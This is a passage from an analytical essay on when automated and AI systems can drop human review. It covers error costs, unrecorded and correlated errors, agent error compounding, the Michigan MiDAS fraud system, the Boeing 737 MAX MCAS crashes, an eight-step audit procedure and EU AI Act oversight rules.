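Elkan's threshold also needs a correction, because it assumes that correct decisions involve no loss. Firing uses up an interceptor whether or not the target is armed. Price aside, the defender should fire only if the chance that this target is armed is greater than the chance that the interceptor will be needed to stop a later armed target. The defender might therefore fire at any target with more than a 5% chance of being armed when the store is full, but hold fire at 50% when it is nearly empty. An automatic system with a fixed threshold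 would keep firing at decoys until it ran out of interceptors.

### Comparing the remedies

The table uses the earlier example of a team that can handle 100 cases a day and receives 95, of which 10 are real. The figures for how well each remedy works are invented, but they illustrate the trade-off each one involves.

| Remedy | Cases per day | Average time | Real cases lost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
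| None | 95 | 0.2 days | 0 |
| Stricter threshold that removes 20 false cases and 1 real one | 74 | 0.04 days | 1 |
| Quota of 80 cases, whatever they contain | 80 | 0.05 days | 1.6 |
| Review before sending that stops 80% of false cases and 2% of real ones | 27 | 0.01 days | 0.2 |

A stricter threshold is the easiest remedy to apply, and curl has adopted a version of it by classing far-fetched flaws as ordinary bugs more often. There is a limit to how strict curl can be, because as Stenberg explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), if curl refuses to list a real vulnerability in the public catalogue, the reporter can appeal and somebody else will list it. A threshold would also not have helped with the Amazon reports, because their problem was missing information.

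In the table, the quota does worse than the threshold on both measures because it discards cases without assessing them. A quota works better when the sender can choose what to send first. Curl allows each contributor only two open proposals for code changes at a time, so that people finish one properly before starting another. The same rule would be unacceptable for reports of child abuse, where the 81st report of the day may be the urgent one.

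Charging senders makes them pay for the work they cause. Stenberg decided against it for curl because collecting small payments from people all over the world creates more work and would deter some who had found real flaws. Collecting fees from five large companies would be much easier, but federal law requires those companies only to report the abuse material they find, not to look for it. A company could avoid fees on its reports by searching less, which would reduce false positives but leave more abuse material undetected.

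Review before sending gives the best result in the table, but someone has to check 95 cases a day. If the receiving team can check a case in a tenth of the time it takes to handle one, it could do the checking itself and still save a lot of time. That would not help at curl, where most of the work is finding out whether a report is real. This takes hours or days, while the repair is usually quick. The sender therefore has to do the checking, but has little reason to while the maintainers review reports at no charge.

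The sender may not need to check every file. The detective in Washington had enough for a warrant application after opening three or four of about 220 videos. If a Google employee had opened one video in each of the 19 reports, the police could have started with those videos, which they were plainly allowed to see, and left the other 200 or so closed until a judge signed the warrant.

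## Errors that are unseen, repeated or shared

If a Google employee opened one video in each abuse report, the company would learn how often its reports are wrong, but nothing about the abusive files its software never flags, because nobody looks at those. So an operator can do the break-even calculation correctly on its own records and still be wrong about the system. The calculation also considers only one error at a time, while in real systems errors are repeated, shared between sites and harmful to people other than the operator.

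### Errors that nobody records

Staff at child maltreatment hotlines decide which calls to follow up. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes that the outcome becomes known only for those calls. Past decisions therefore hide the true outcome (the "label") of some cases, which De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) call the selective labels problem in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*.

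The table applies it to the first section's example, in which a system screens 10,000 cases and makes 495 false alarms and 5 misses.

| Outcomes the organisation records | Errors it sees | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 cases | 500 | 5% |
| Only the 590 alarms | 495 | 84% |
| Only the 9,410 cleared cases | 5 | 0.05% |

An office that investigates alarms and closes everything else is in the second row. It sees no misses, so the system's sensitivity appears to be 100% when it is actually 95%. Its records would look the same if the system had missed 50 real cases instead of 5.

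A lender that rejects everyone its system flags is in the third row, because it never learns which of them would have repaid. It sees 5 errors out of 500 and may conclude that false positives are rare as well as cheap.

Records from before an organisation removed review can also understate how often the system would be wrong on its own. Suppose a system recommends approving 1,000 applications, and reviewers stop 100 of them because of something in a paper file that the system never receives. Of the 900 that go ahead, 9 turn out to be mistakes, a recorded error rate of 1%. If 30 of the 100 stopped applications would also have been mistakes, the system's error rate without review would be 3.9%. When a mistake costs as much as 50 reviews, the expected cost of mistakes per case is half the cost of a review at the recorded rate and almost twice the cost of a review at the true rate. The recorded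 rate therefore favours removing review, even though the true rate may well favour keeping it.

Statistics can correct for this only in part. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that an analyst can adjust for what influenced the reviewers only if it is in the data, which rules out, for instance, a paper file that nobody entered. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the standard corrections often fail even when the data are complete. If reviewers always stop a certain kind of case, for instance, the data contain no outcomes for those cases. Without further assumptions, the analyst can give only a range. In the example, the true error rate lies between 0.9%, if none of the 100 stopped applications was a mistake, and 10.9%, if all of them were.

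In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) dealt with the problem of unseen errors in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature or require cash bail. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have committed no new crime if released on a signature. Nobody can observe this error directly, because the person was not released on a signature.

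The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw a recommendation based on a risk score. Because the choice was random, about the same share of people in each group would have stayed out of trouble if released. If the judge released fewer of these people after seeing the recommendation, more of them must have been given cash bail, and those are false positives. The comparison therefore shows how much the recommendation changed the number of false positives, but not how many there were. In 1,891 cases, the recommendation made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy.

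The trial never let the score decide alone, and the judge went against it in slightly more than 30% of cases, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only set limits on how the score would have performed by itself. It would clearly have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge did, without a significant difference in misses overall. They then varied the weight given to needless bail (a false positive) from a hundredth to a hundred times that of a miss. The judge did better when a false positive counted at least 1.78 times as much as a miss. Below that the data were inconclusive, and no weighting favoured the score acting alone. So even a judge who thinks needless bail does very little harm has no evidence here for handing over the decision. These results are interim and cover about 40% of the trial's cases.

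The argument for autonomy is stronger where the outcome becomes known whatever the system does. The Columbia River's temperature can be checked against the 18°C threshold whether or not the classifier predicted a warm day, so the classifier's operator can count both false alarms and missed warm days. Elsewhere, the operator has to check the outcomes of a sample of the cases it would normally never see.

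### Errors that repeat

If an agent has a 0.5% chance of error on each action and its errors are independent, its chance of getting 200 actions right is 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37%. The chance of at least one error is therefore 63%. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls this the textbook picture of why long tasks fail.

The 63% chance of at least one error corresponds to only one expected error in 200 actions. If that error can be fixed with a single retry, checking all 200 actions to avoid it isn't worthwhile. The danger depends on how errors combine.

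Some errors cancel out. A stock system that orders one crate too many or one too few at random will typically be off by about 10 crates after 100 errors, because the net error grows with the square root of the number of errors. If it always orders one too many, it will be off by 100. A system tuned to prefer false positives errs mostly in one direction, so its operator cannot count on errors cancelling out.

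As long as the clinic has room, ten needless appointments do about ten times the harm of one, so the break-even calculation for a single case remains valid for all of them.

One error can also make later errors more likely. Suppose the agent's chance of error rises from 0.5% to 5% per action after its first error. The chance of at least one error in 200 actions is still 63%, but the expected number of errors rises from 1 to 4.3. If a person checked the work after 50, 100 and 150 actions and corrected any errors, the expected number would fall to about 2. An operator who assesses each error separately misses this benefit, because F should include the later errors that an early one causes.

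*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examined failed runs for signs of what it calls self-conditioning, in which an agent repeats its earlier mistakes until the whole task fails. It estimates that this pattern resembles what happened in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks. The figures are rough because the researchers classified the failures by hand and could not always say objectively which step was wrong. They also come from agents that are at least a year old.

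Reviewing actions one at a time may not reveal an earlier mistake. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that wrongly assume they are in a certain folder or own a certain file, and never check. Each later action could be reasonable if the assumption were true, so a reviewer who sees only the latest command has little reason to object.

Whether an error produces a message also matters. *ASIWorld* (2026) tested agents in a simulated survival world. Most eventually recovered from explicit errors, often after much trial and error, but they struggled to complete long sequences of steps without error messages to prompt them. Wrongly blocking an action produces an error message, but deleting the wrong file usually does not.

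Long tasks also weaken a remedy from an earlier section, which is to start the task with a sentence stating what the agent may touch. Agents compress the record of their earlier work to save space, and *The Horizon Gap* cites evidence that this can silently erase safety constraints. A constraint that has not come up for hours looks irrelevant to the task until the agent violates it. An operator who relies on such a sentence should keep it outside the record that the agent compresses.

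The argument therefore still holds for repeated errors when each one does a small, separate harm and doesn't make the next more likely. If that is uncertain, it helps to limit repetition, as Claude Code's auto mode does with consecutive blocks.

### Errors that many sites share

Suppose 100 clinics each have a 1% chance in any month of a failure that causes one unit of loss. The clinics may fail independently, or they may all run the same model and fail together.

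| | Independent failures | Shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost per month | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no clinic fails | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that ten or more fail at once | about 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 |

The expected cost is the same whether failures are independent or shared, so a calculation that uses only averages doesn't distinguish between them. This doesn't matter if costs simply add up and somebody can cover the losses from a bad month. But suppose neighbouring hospitals can absorb ten failures at the normal cost, and every further failure costs five times as much. The expected cost then remains about 1 with independent failures but rises to 4.6 with shared ones.

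Shared failures also make a good safety record less informative. The clinics with the shared model have about a 60% chance of going 50 months without any failure. Their operator could then report 5,000 clinic-months without an incident, but these are only 50 independent observations.

An ordinary error can also do more harm when decision-makers share a model. If five employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 10% of the time, independently, the chance that all five do so is 1 in 100,000. If they use the same model, it is 1 in 10. A wrong rejection normally does little harm partly because the applicant can go elsewhere, and a shared model removes that option. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal study of this problem to Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than separate,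 less precise judgements would.

Different companies' models also make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. It found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together perfectly. Some answers may have been in the models' training data, which would distort the result.

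The figures also need correcting for the difficulty of the questions, which accounts for part of the correlation. Two good forecasters who both give an event a 70% chance will both be wrong by 70 points if it does not happen, even if they have never shared any information. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that a claim of excessive agreement depends on the researcher's baseline for independence and choice of models and questions. The cause of the agreement may not matter much, however, to an operator worried about simultaneous failure.

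Copies of one model are even less use as second opinions. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents running the same model, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. The standard formula for the number of independent forecasters that N correlated ones are worth is:

effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1) × correlation]

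Ten agents with a correlation of 0.68 are worth about 1.4 independent agents. In the simulated market, ten honest agents were right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent alone, which was right 70.2% of the time.

Shared errors matter to anyone who replaces a human reviewer with a second AI. If two models are each wrong in 5% of cases and their errors are independent, the second is right in 95% of the cases the first gets wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.68, that falls to about 30%. A model that looks specifically for faults may do better than one that just answers the same question, so an operator should test the reviewing model on planted errors.

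An operator can limit the damage by introducing a new version at a few sites first and keeping a way to switch it off everywhere. With those precautions, the average cost is a reasonable guide as long as losses at one site don't worsen losses at another.

### Errors that other people pay for

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The state was short of money, and its auditors had found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpaid benefits. The agency lost money when it missed a fraud, but the harm from a false accusation fell on the person accused.

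*Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2020) describes how MiDAS could handle a fraud case with no person involved. It flagged a claim, sent the claimant a questionnaire, decided the case by fixed rules, issued a notice of fraud and started collecting the money. The court called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". According to a court opinion published by FindLaw, simply failing to return the questionnaire led to a finding of fraud.

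One rule caused many errors. The agency spread each person's quarterly wages evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks, then lost their job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned $500 a week throughout, and so to have worked while claiming.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed 62,784 cases from October 2013 to August 2015 in which it had imposed a fraud penalty and the person had not appealed. It published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

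| How the agency made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | about 70% |

The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of 22,427 cases (Associated Press, 2017). The agency also said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. Many of these people therefore did owe money but were falsely accused of fraud. Gilman, in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, reports fraud penalties of 400%, which would turn a $1,000 overpayment into a $5,000 debt.

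The lower reversal rate for cases with an investigator suggests that human review helped, although the agency may have referred different kinds of cases to investigators. But a 44% reversal rate is still very high. Reviewers cannot catch a faulty rule if they follow it too. Partway through the review of cases with some staff involvement, the agency had reversed 6,872 findings, 72% of them because of wage averaging (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017)).

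The harm was also hard to undo. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refund the following June and didn't accept until September that he had done nothing wrong. Teddy Broe missed his notices because the agency had sent them to an online account he no longer used. Both men got their money back, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes others who lost homes or had wages garnished, and Gilman counts more than a thousand bankruptcies.

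Checking the cases would have taken little work by comparison. An investigator who spent an hour on each fully automated case and caught only half of the wrong findings would have prevented one false accusation for about every 2.4 hours of work.

The agency had little financial reason to do that work, because accusations brought in money. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that penalties and interest in a state fund grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that the legislature took $10 million of it to help balance the budget. For the agency, F could even be negative, in which case no break-even calculation would justify a check.

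Warnings from inside the agency did not stop the system quickly either. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer there, testified that his superiors had ignored his advice against the rules for finding fraud, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. The director switched off the automatic decisions around August 2015, after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often.

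The agency's final review led to refunds of more than $20.8 million. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs could also seek damages, and a court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement on 29 January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024)). The settlement covered about 3,000 people, an average of roughly $6,700 each before any deductions. Michigan Public (2022) noted that not everyone the agency had wrongly accused was eligible.

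An agency could still let software flag suspicious claims by itself, since a flag that only leads to a conversation does little harm. The US Department of Labor told Michigan in September 2015 that it had to investigate fully and let the claimant respond before finding fraud. If the agency also had to compensate people it wrongly accused, its estimate of F would be closer to theirs.

### The correction that pilots were supposed to make

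Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when a company treats an error as minor because it expects a person to correct it. The plane's larger engines tended to push its nose up when it met the oncoming air at a steep angle. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), an automatic function that is not AI, to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time and acted without the pilots' approval.

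Boeing considered that MCAS might act when it should not. It rated this "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would notice the stabiliser moving and counter it immediately. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. It did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause this movement in flight, so the test pilots never faced the other alarms that the same fault would set off.

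On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. MCAS then pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew brought it back up, and five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. MCAS stopped while the wing flaps were out, then pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered every push, but only partly countered the last few. All 189 people on board died.

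The pilots' corrections allowed the pushes to repeat. America's aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), found that releasing the trim switch reset MCAS, which acted again five seconds later if the sensor reading was still high. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, regardless of its position. If the crew did not fully reverse each movement, the movements added up until the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that Indonesian investigators found Boeing had never considered repeated activations in its simulator tests.

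A high success rate for one correction can hide this danger. A pilot with a 95% chance of fully countering each push has only a 36% chance of fully countering 20 in a row, even without getting tired or distracted.

Another crew had met the same fault on the plane's previous flight. After several pushes, the captain cut the power to the stabiliser's motor and landed safely, so a crew could respond as Boeing expected, though not immediately. But because the captain had corrected the error, it went largely unseen. The flight and maintenance logs did not mention the uncontrolled stabiliser, and the next crew knew nothing about it, according to AVweb's *Faulty Design, Weak Pilot Training and Maintenance Lapses Caused 737 MAX Crash*.

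After the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots to cut the power and leave it off. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 apparently cut it after the second push, but the stabiliser was still holding the nose down and they had to keep pulling against it. About half a minute before impact, the flight data suggest, the power was back on. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

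The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alarms at once would affect pilots. Boeing had in effect measured the reviewer's accuracy (a in the break-even formula) on an easier problem than the real one. The faulty sensor both caused the machine's error and made it harder for the pilots to recognise.

Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and allows only one push for each event. It also stops moving the stabiliser while the pilots can still raise the nose with the column. With those limits, a false activation does much less harm even if the pilots respond slowly.

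## How to audit the claim

Boeing tested its assumption about pilots, but in a simulator without the alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. An organisation that wants to remove human review can make a similar mistake if it tests the system on easy cases or counts only some of its errors. The eight steps below guard against this. If the claim fails any step, people should keep reviewing the cases concerned.

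### 1. List the costs of both errors

The auditor first lists every consequence of a false positive and of a miss, who bears it, and how it changes as errors become more frequent. For example, a bank might want software to block suspicious card payments without an analyst's five-minute check. The figures below are invented.

| Cost of one wrongly blocked payment | Who bears it | At 20 a day | At 200 a day |
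|---|---|---|---|
| Answering the customer's call | The bank | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time and trouble | The customer | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Longer waits on the phone line | Other customers, including fraud victims | 1 minute | 15 minutes |
| Total | | 17 minutes | 31 minutes |

If the bank counts only its own staff's time, a false positive is as burdensome as 1.2 reviews, below the break-even of about 1.4 in the earlier worked example. Including the burden on everyone else raises the figure to 3.4 reviews on a quiet day and 6.2 on a busy one. The claim fails this step if it holds only when someone's burden is left out, or only at a volume that the operator expects to exceed.

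### 2. Count errors per automatic action

The auditor should divide the errors by the number of decisions that the system will make alone. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a British trial of chest X-ray software. The significant miss rate was 0.05% of all films, but 0.25% of those that would have gone unread.

An operator can improve the lower figure, the rate across all films, without making anyone safer. If the hospitals had run another 63,083 plainly abnormal films through the software and it had flagged every one, that rate would have halved, but the cleared films would have been just as risky as before.

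The auditor should also measure errors in the same unit as the review that the organisation wants to drop. If a person used to approve an agent's whole task, the auditor should count the share of tasks with an error, which can be far higher than the share of individual actions with one. The claim fails if the error rate per automatic decision is above the break-even rate, whatever the headline rate.

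### 3. Run the system silently beside people

Storey and colleagues ran a silent trial at five hospital sites for 12 months, long enough to include every season. People continued to decide every case. In a trial like this, those people must not see the system's answers, and the operator should test the exact version and threshold it plans to release.

The disagreements are the most useful result. If a clerk stopped a payment because of a letter that the system never receives, a better model would not have helped, and the claim fails for such cases. If people stop very little, the argument for keeping their review is weaker. To measure how much they catch, the auditor can plant known errors among the cases, as Anthropic did with its testers.

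During a silent run, the organisation learns the outcomes only of cases that people approved, so the auditor has to follow up some of the others separately. The run also cannot show how people will behave once the system acts. For example, applicants may learn what gets approved. A release to a few sites should therefore come between the silent run and full use.

### 4. Work out how much evidence is enough

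Even a clean record leaves some doubt about the error rate. If the true rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

95% upper bound on the error rate ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.)

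Suppose that an error costs as much as C reviews and that reviewers are perfect. Review is then worth its cost if the error rate is above 1/C. To justify dropping it, the upper bound has to be below 1/C, which means:

n > 3C

Finding no errors in 250 cases, the number of patients in Utah's first phase, would support autonomy only if an error costs less than about 83 times as much as a review. There would be much less evidence on individual drugs. If only five of the 250 renewals were for a particular drug and all five were correct, the error rate for that drug could still be as high as 45%.

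The result also holds for imperfect reviewers if they judge the trial cases as carefully as in normal service. If they catch only half of the errors, a clean record is weaker evidence that the system is safe, but their review is also worth half as much, and the two effects cancel out. The 3C rule requires more evidence than necessary if the reviewers are more careful than usual during the trial, and too little if they are less careful.

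Each error found in the trial raises the number of cases needed.

| Errors found | 95% upper bound | Cases needed if an error costs 100 reviews | Highest error cost that 250 cases support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 300 | 83 reviews |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 474 | 53 reviews |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 630 | 40 reviews |
| 5 | 10.5 / n | 1,051 | 24 reviews |

Utah's stricter test for Legion requires more than 98% agreement on 250 requests, which allows up to four disagreements. If all four were errors, passing would support autonomy only if an error cost less than about 27 reviews.

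A small trial will also reject many good systems. When an error costs as much as 100 reviews, the break-even error rate is 1%. A system with half that rate has only a 22% chance of passing a 300-case trial that allows no errors. A 2,000-case trial that allows up to 12 errors is about as unlikely to pass a system at the break-even rate, but it passes the better system 79% of the time.

The auditor has to set the number of cases before testing starts. If a supplier can restart the count after every error, a system with a 1% error rate has about a 63% chance of getting through 300 cases in a row without an error within 20 attempts. The claim fails at this step if the upper bound on the error rate is above the break-even rate, even when the observed error rate is below it.

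### 5. Vary the costs

Nobody can measure exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, so the auditor should check whether the conclusion survives other plausible ratios. Decision-curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006 to evaluate medical prediction models, is a simple way to do this. It gives each policy a score:

net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × t / (1 − t)

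TP is the number of true alarms, FP the number of false alarms, and n the number of cases. The threshold probability, t, is the chance of danger at which acting is just worthwhile. Elkan's rule sets t / (1 − t) equal to F / M, so someone whose threshold is 1% counts 99 false alarms as cancelling one true alarm. The analyst plots the score over a range of thresholds and compares it with the scores for acting on every case and for never acting, which is always zero.

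In the first section's example, the system raises 95 true alarms and 495 false ones in 10,000 cases. At a threshold of 1%, its net benefit is (95 − 495/99) / 10,000, or 0.009, which is equivalent to catching 90 of the 100 real cases with no false alarms. At a threshold of 10%, the equivalent is 40 cases. For the stricter system from the section on alarm fatigue, with 80 true alarms and 50 false ones, the equivalents are 79 cases at 1% and 74 at 10%. The first system is therefore better only for someone who considers a miss more than about 30 times as bad as a false alarm.

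That comparison helps to choose a system but leaves out the effort of reviewing. To include it, the auditor can subtract the number of reviews divided by M, the cost of a miss in reviews. The table does this for a miss that costs 100 reviews and a reviewer who checks all 590 alarms with 95% accuracy. It expresses net benefit as the equivalent number of real cases caught, and keeps each system's alarms the same throughout. (A full decision curve would move the system's threshold along with t.)

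| Policy | False alarm costs 1 review | 3 reviews | 10 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on every case | 1 | −197 | −890 |
| Stricter system alone | 79.5 | 78.5 | 75.0 |
| Sensitive system alone | 90.1 | 80.2 | 45.5 |
| Sensitive system with review | 84.1 | 83.6 | 81.9 |

If a miss costs 100 reviews, the sensitive system does better alone when a false alarm costs less than about 2.3 reviews, and better with a reviewer when it costs more. If a miss costs 1,000 reviews, that crossing point rises to about 11, because the reviewer wrongly cancels about five true alarms. An auditor should publish the crossing point along with the verdict so that readers can apply their own values. The claim is doubtful if the cost estimates from the first step fall on both sides of the crossing point.

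### 6. Sample automatic decisions after release

Once nobody reviews the automatic decisions, the operator needs to check a random sample to learn how often they are wrong. Reviewers should judge each sampled case without knowing what the system decided. Ideally, they also should not know that the case is part of an audit, and the operator can hide this by mixing sampled cases into the reviewers' ordinary work.

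If the operator checks a share s of decisions, about 3/s errors will occur before the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one. That number is the same whether errors are common or rare. It is about 300 for a 1% sample, and between 28 and 58 for the 5 to 10% of renewals that Utah plans to check in its last phase. Sampling is therefore a poor safeguard against errors so serious that 28 of them would be unacceptable.

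The sample also has to include cases in which the system refused or did nothing. In the first section's example, 5 of the 9,410 cleared cases are misses, so an auditor would need to check about 4,200 of them at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one. It is more efficient to concentrate on the cases that came closest to setting off an alarm. An auditor could check all of the 500 highest-scoring cleared cases and a random 5% of the other 8,910, which takes about 950 checks. Each miss found in the second group counts as 20, because only one in 20 of those cases was checked, and this keeps the estimate unbiased. Dropping the second group would save 446 checks, but then nobody would be looking for misses that the system was confident about.

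Escalated cases also need checking, because a system can keep its automatic error rate low by handing almost everything to staff, which saves little work. Needless escalations also show where the system could safely act without review more often.

The claim fails if the upper bound on the sampled error rate is above the break-even rate. It also fails if the reviewers miss most of the errors planted among their cases, because their clean results are then weak evidence that the AI's actions were correct.

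### 7. Track queues, responses, appeals and groups

Some costs from the first step appear only in what people do after the system has acted. The operator should track how long real cases wait, how quickly people respond to true alarms, how many people appeal, and how many appeals succeed. If people respond to true alarms more slowly than before release, F has risen, even if the system's accuracy has not changed. Few appeals prove little, since people may not know they can appeal. If there are few appeals but a high share succeed, there may be many similar errors that nobody has contested.

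The claim can also hold on average but be false for one group. Suppose the system makes 10,000 automatic decisions and gets 1% wrong, and an error costs as much as 50 reviews. The break-even error rate is 2%, so the system passes. But if 500 of the decisions concern people who file in a second language, and 30 of those are wrong, the error rate for this group is 6%, three times the break-even rate. The operator should restore review for this group and can leave the other decisions automatic.

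A random sample of 1,000 decisions would include only about 50 people from that group and about three of the errors, so the auditor has to sample small groups more heavily. But if the auditor tests 20 groups and each test has a 5% chance of a false result, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will look worse than it is. A second sample from a group that looks worse can show whether the result was false.

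### 8. Decide in advance what restores review

An operator that has already cut its review staff has a reason to explain away bad results. It should therefore write down, before release, which results will bring review back. For example, it could check 300 automatic decisions a month and restore review if four or more are wrong. If the true error rate is 0.3%, this rule has about a 1% chance of restoring review needlessly in any month. If the rate rises to 3%, the rule has a 98% chance of detecting the increase within one month.

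Some triggers work without counting errors. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* includes a safeguard that raised the estimated risk on any day whose data looked unlike the training data. When this sends a case to a person, the expected cost is at most R + (1 − a) × M, where R is the cost of a review, a is the reviewer's accuracy, and M is the larger of the two error costs. If the reviewer is 95% accurate and a miss costs as much as 100 reviews, the expected cost is at most 6 reviews, however wrong the model has become. But the safeguard cannot detect a change in the right answer when the data look the same. For example, if a regulator publishes a new warning about a drug, a renewal that was correct yesterday may be wrong today for an identical patient.

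The evidence also goes out of date when the operator changes the model, the threshold or the kinds of case the system handles. The operator doesn't always have to collect all of it again. It can run the new version on 10,000 cases that people have already judged, and have them first review any where the old and new versions give different answers. This works only if future cases resemble the old ones, so it doesn't help when the system takes on a new kind of case.

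A rule that restores review also requires people who can still review. If the operator has moved all the reviewers to other jobs, training new ones may take months. The monthly sample helps by keeping a few people in practice. The claim fails unless someone has the authority, the staff and a written duty to turn review back on.

### Who should audit

The operator has the records but benefits from finding that review is unnecessary, and the supplier wants to sell a system that works alone. The current reviewers have the opposite interest if that finding would end their jobs.

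It makes sense for the operator to supply the records and for an outside auditor to draw the sample, plant the errors and publish the result. Those affected by false positives, such as an ambulance service or a patients' group, should have a say in how heavily each one counts. The auditor's fee should not depend on the verdict, and the operator should not be able to discard a sample after seeing the results. For a system that sorts internal email, a separate team inside the company is probably enough.

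### When experts disagree about the right answer

These calculations assume that somebody can tell whether a decision was wrong. If the auditor treats one expert's opinion as the truth, and that expert is wrong 5% of the time, a perfect system will appear to be wrong 5% of the time. An auditor using this method could not justify removing human review where an error costs more than 20 times as much as a review.

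If three such experts judged independently, their majority would be wrong only about 0.7% of the time, but experts with the same training often make the same mistakes. If the auditor uses a panel only to settle disagreements between the system and the first expert, the system's measured error rate can only fall, as it did in Utah's results. The panel should therefore also judge a random sample of the cases on which the system and the first expert agreed. When the true answer emerges later, for instance when a patient turns out to have cancer, the auditor should use it instead of the experts' opinions.

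The definition of an error can matter more than the number of experts. In the British X-ray trial, the software called 12,422 films normal. The published percentages imply that about 750 of these had radiologists' reports that the researchers' language-processing software had labelled abnormal. The researchers excluded 412 labelling errors and found 31 clinically significant misses. If all 412 were among the 750, there were about 750 errors counting every conflict with a label, about 340 after excluding labelling errors, and 31 counting only clinically significant misses.

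| What counts as an error | Errors | Films read to find one |
|---|---|---|
| Any mismatch with the label | about 750 | 17 |
| Any mismatch except labelling errors | about 340 | 37 |
| Only clinically significant misses | 31 | 400 |

The strictest definition is too harsh because it counts another program's mistakes against the X-ray software. The most lenient one depends on a judgement about which findings matter, and a patient may disagree with that judgement. An auditor should report the result under each reasonable definition. If the claim holds under all of them, the choice of definition does not matter. If it holds only under the most lenient one, the operator should say so and explain why it chose that definition.

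Expert disagreement can also be a reason to escalate a case. If half of a panel would renew a prescription and half would want a blood test first, there is no clear right answer. It is reasonable for the system to act without human review only if neither choice would do much harm.

### What European and American rules require

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the human oversight rule in the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias.

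The article requires people to check each decision only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a camera. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. For other high-risk systems, oversight must be in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. An operator could therefore comply without reviewing individual decisions, as long as people can monitor the system and step in. The article sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch.

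The rule does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. A model on the market by then can stay on sale without meeting the requirements until its design changes significantly. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

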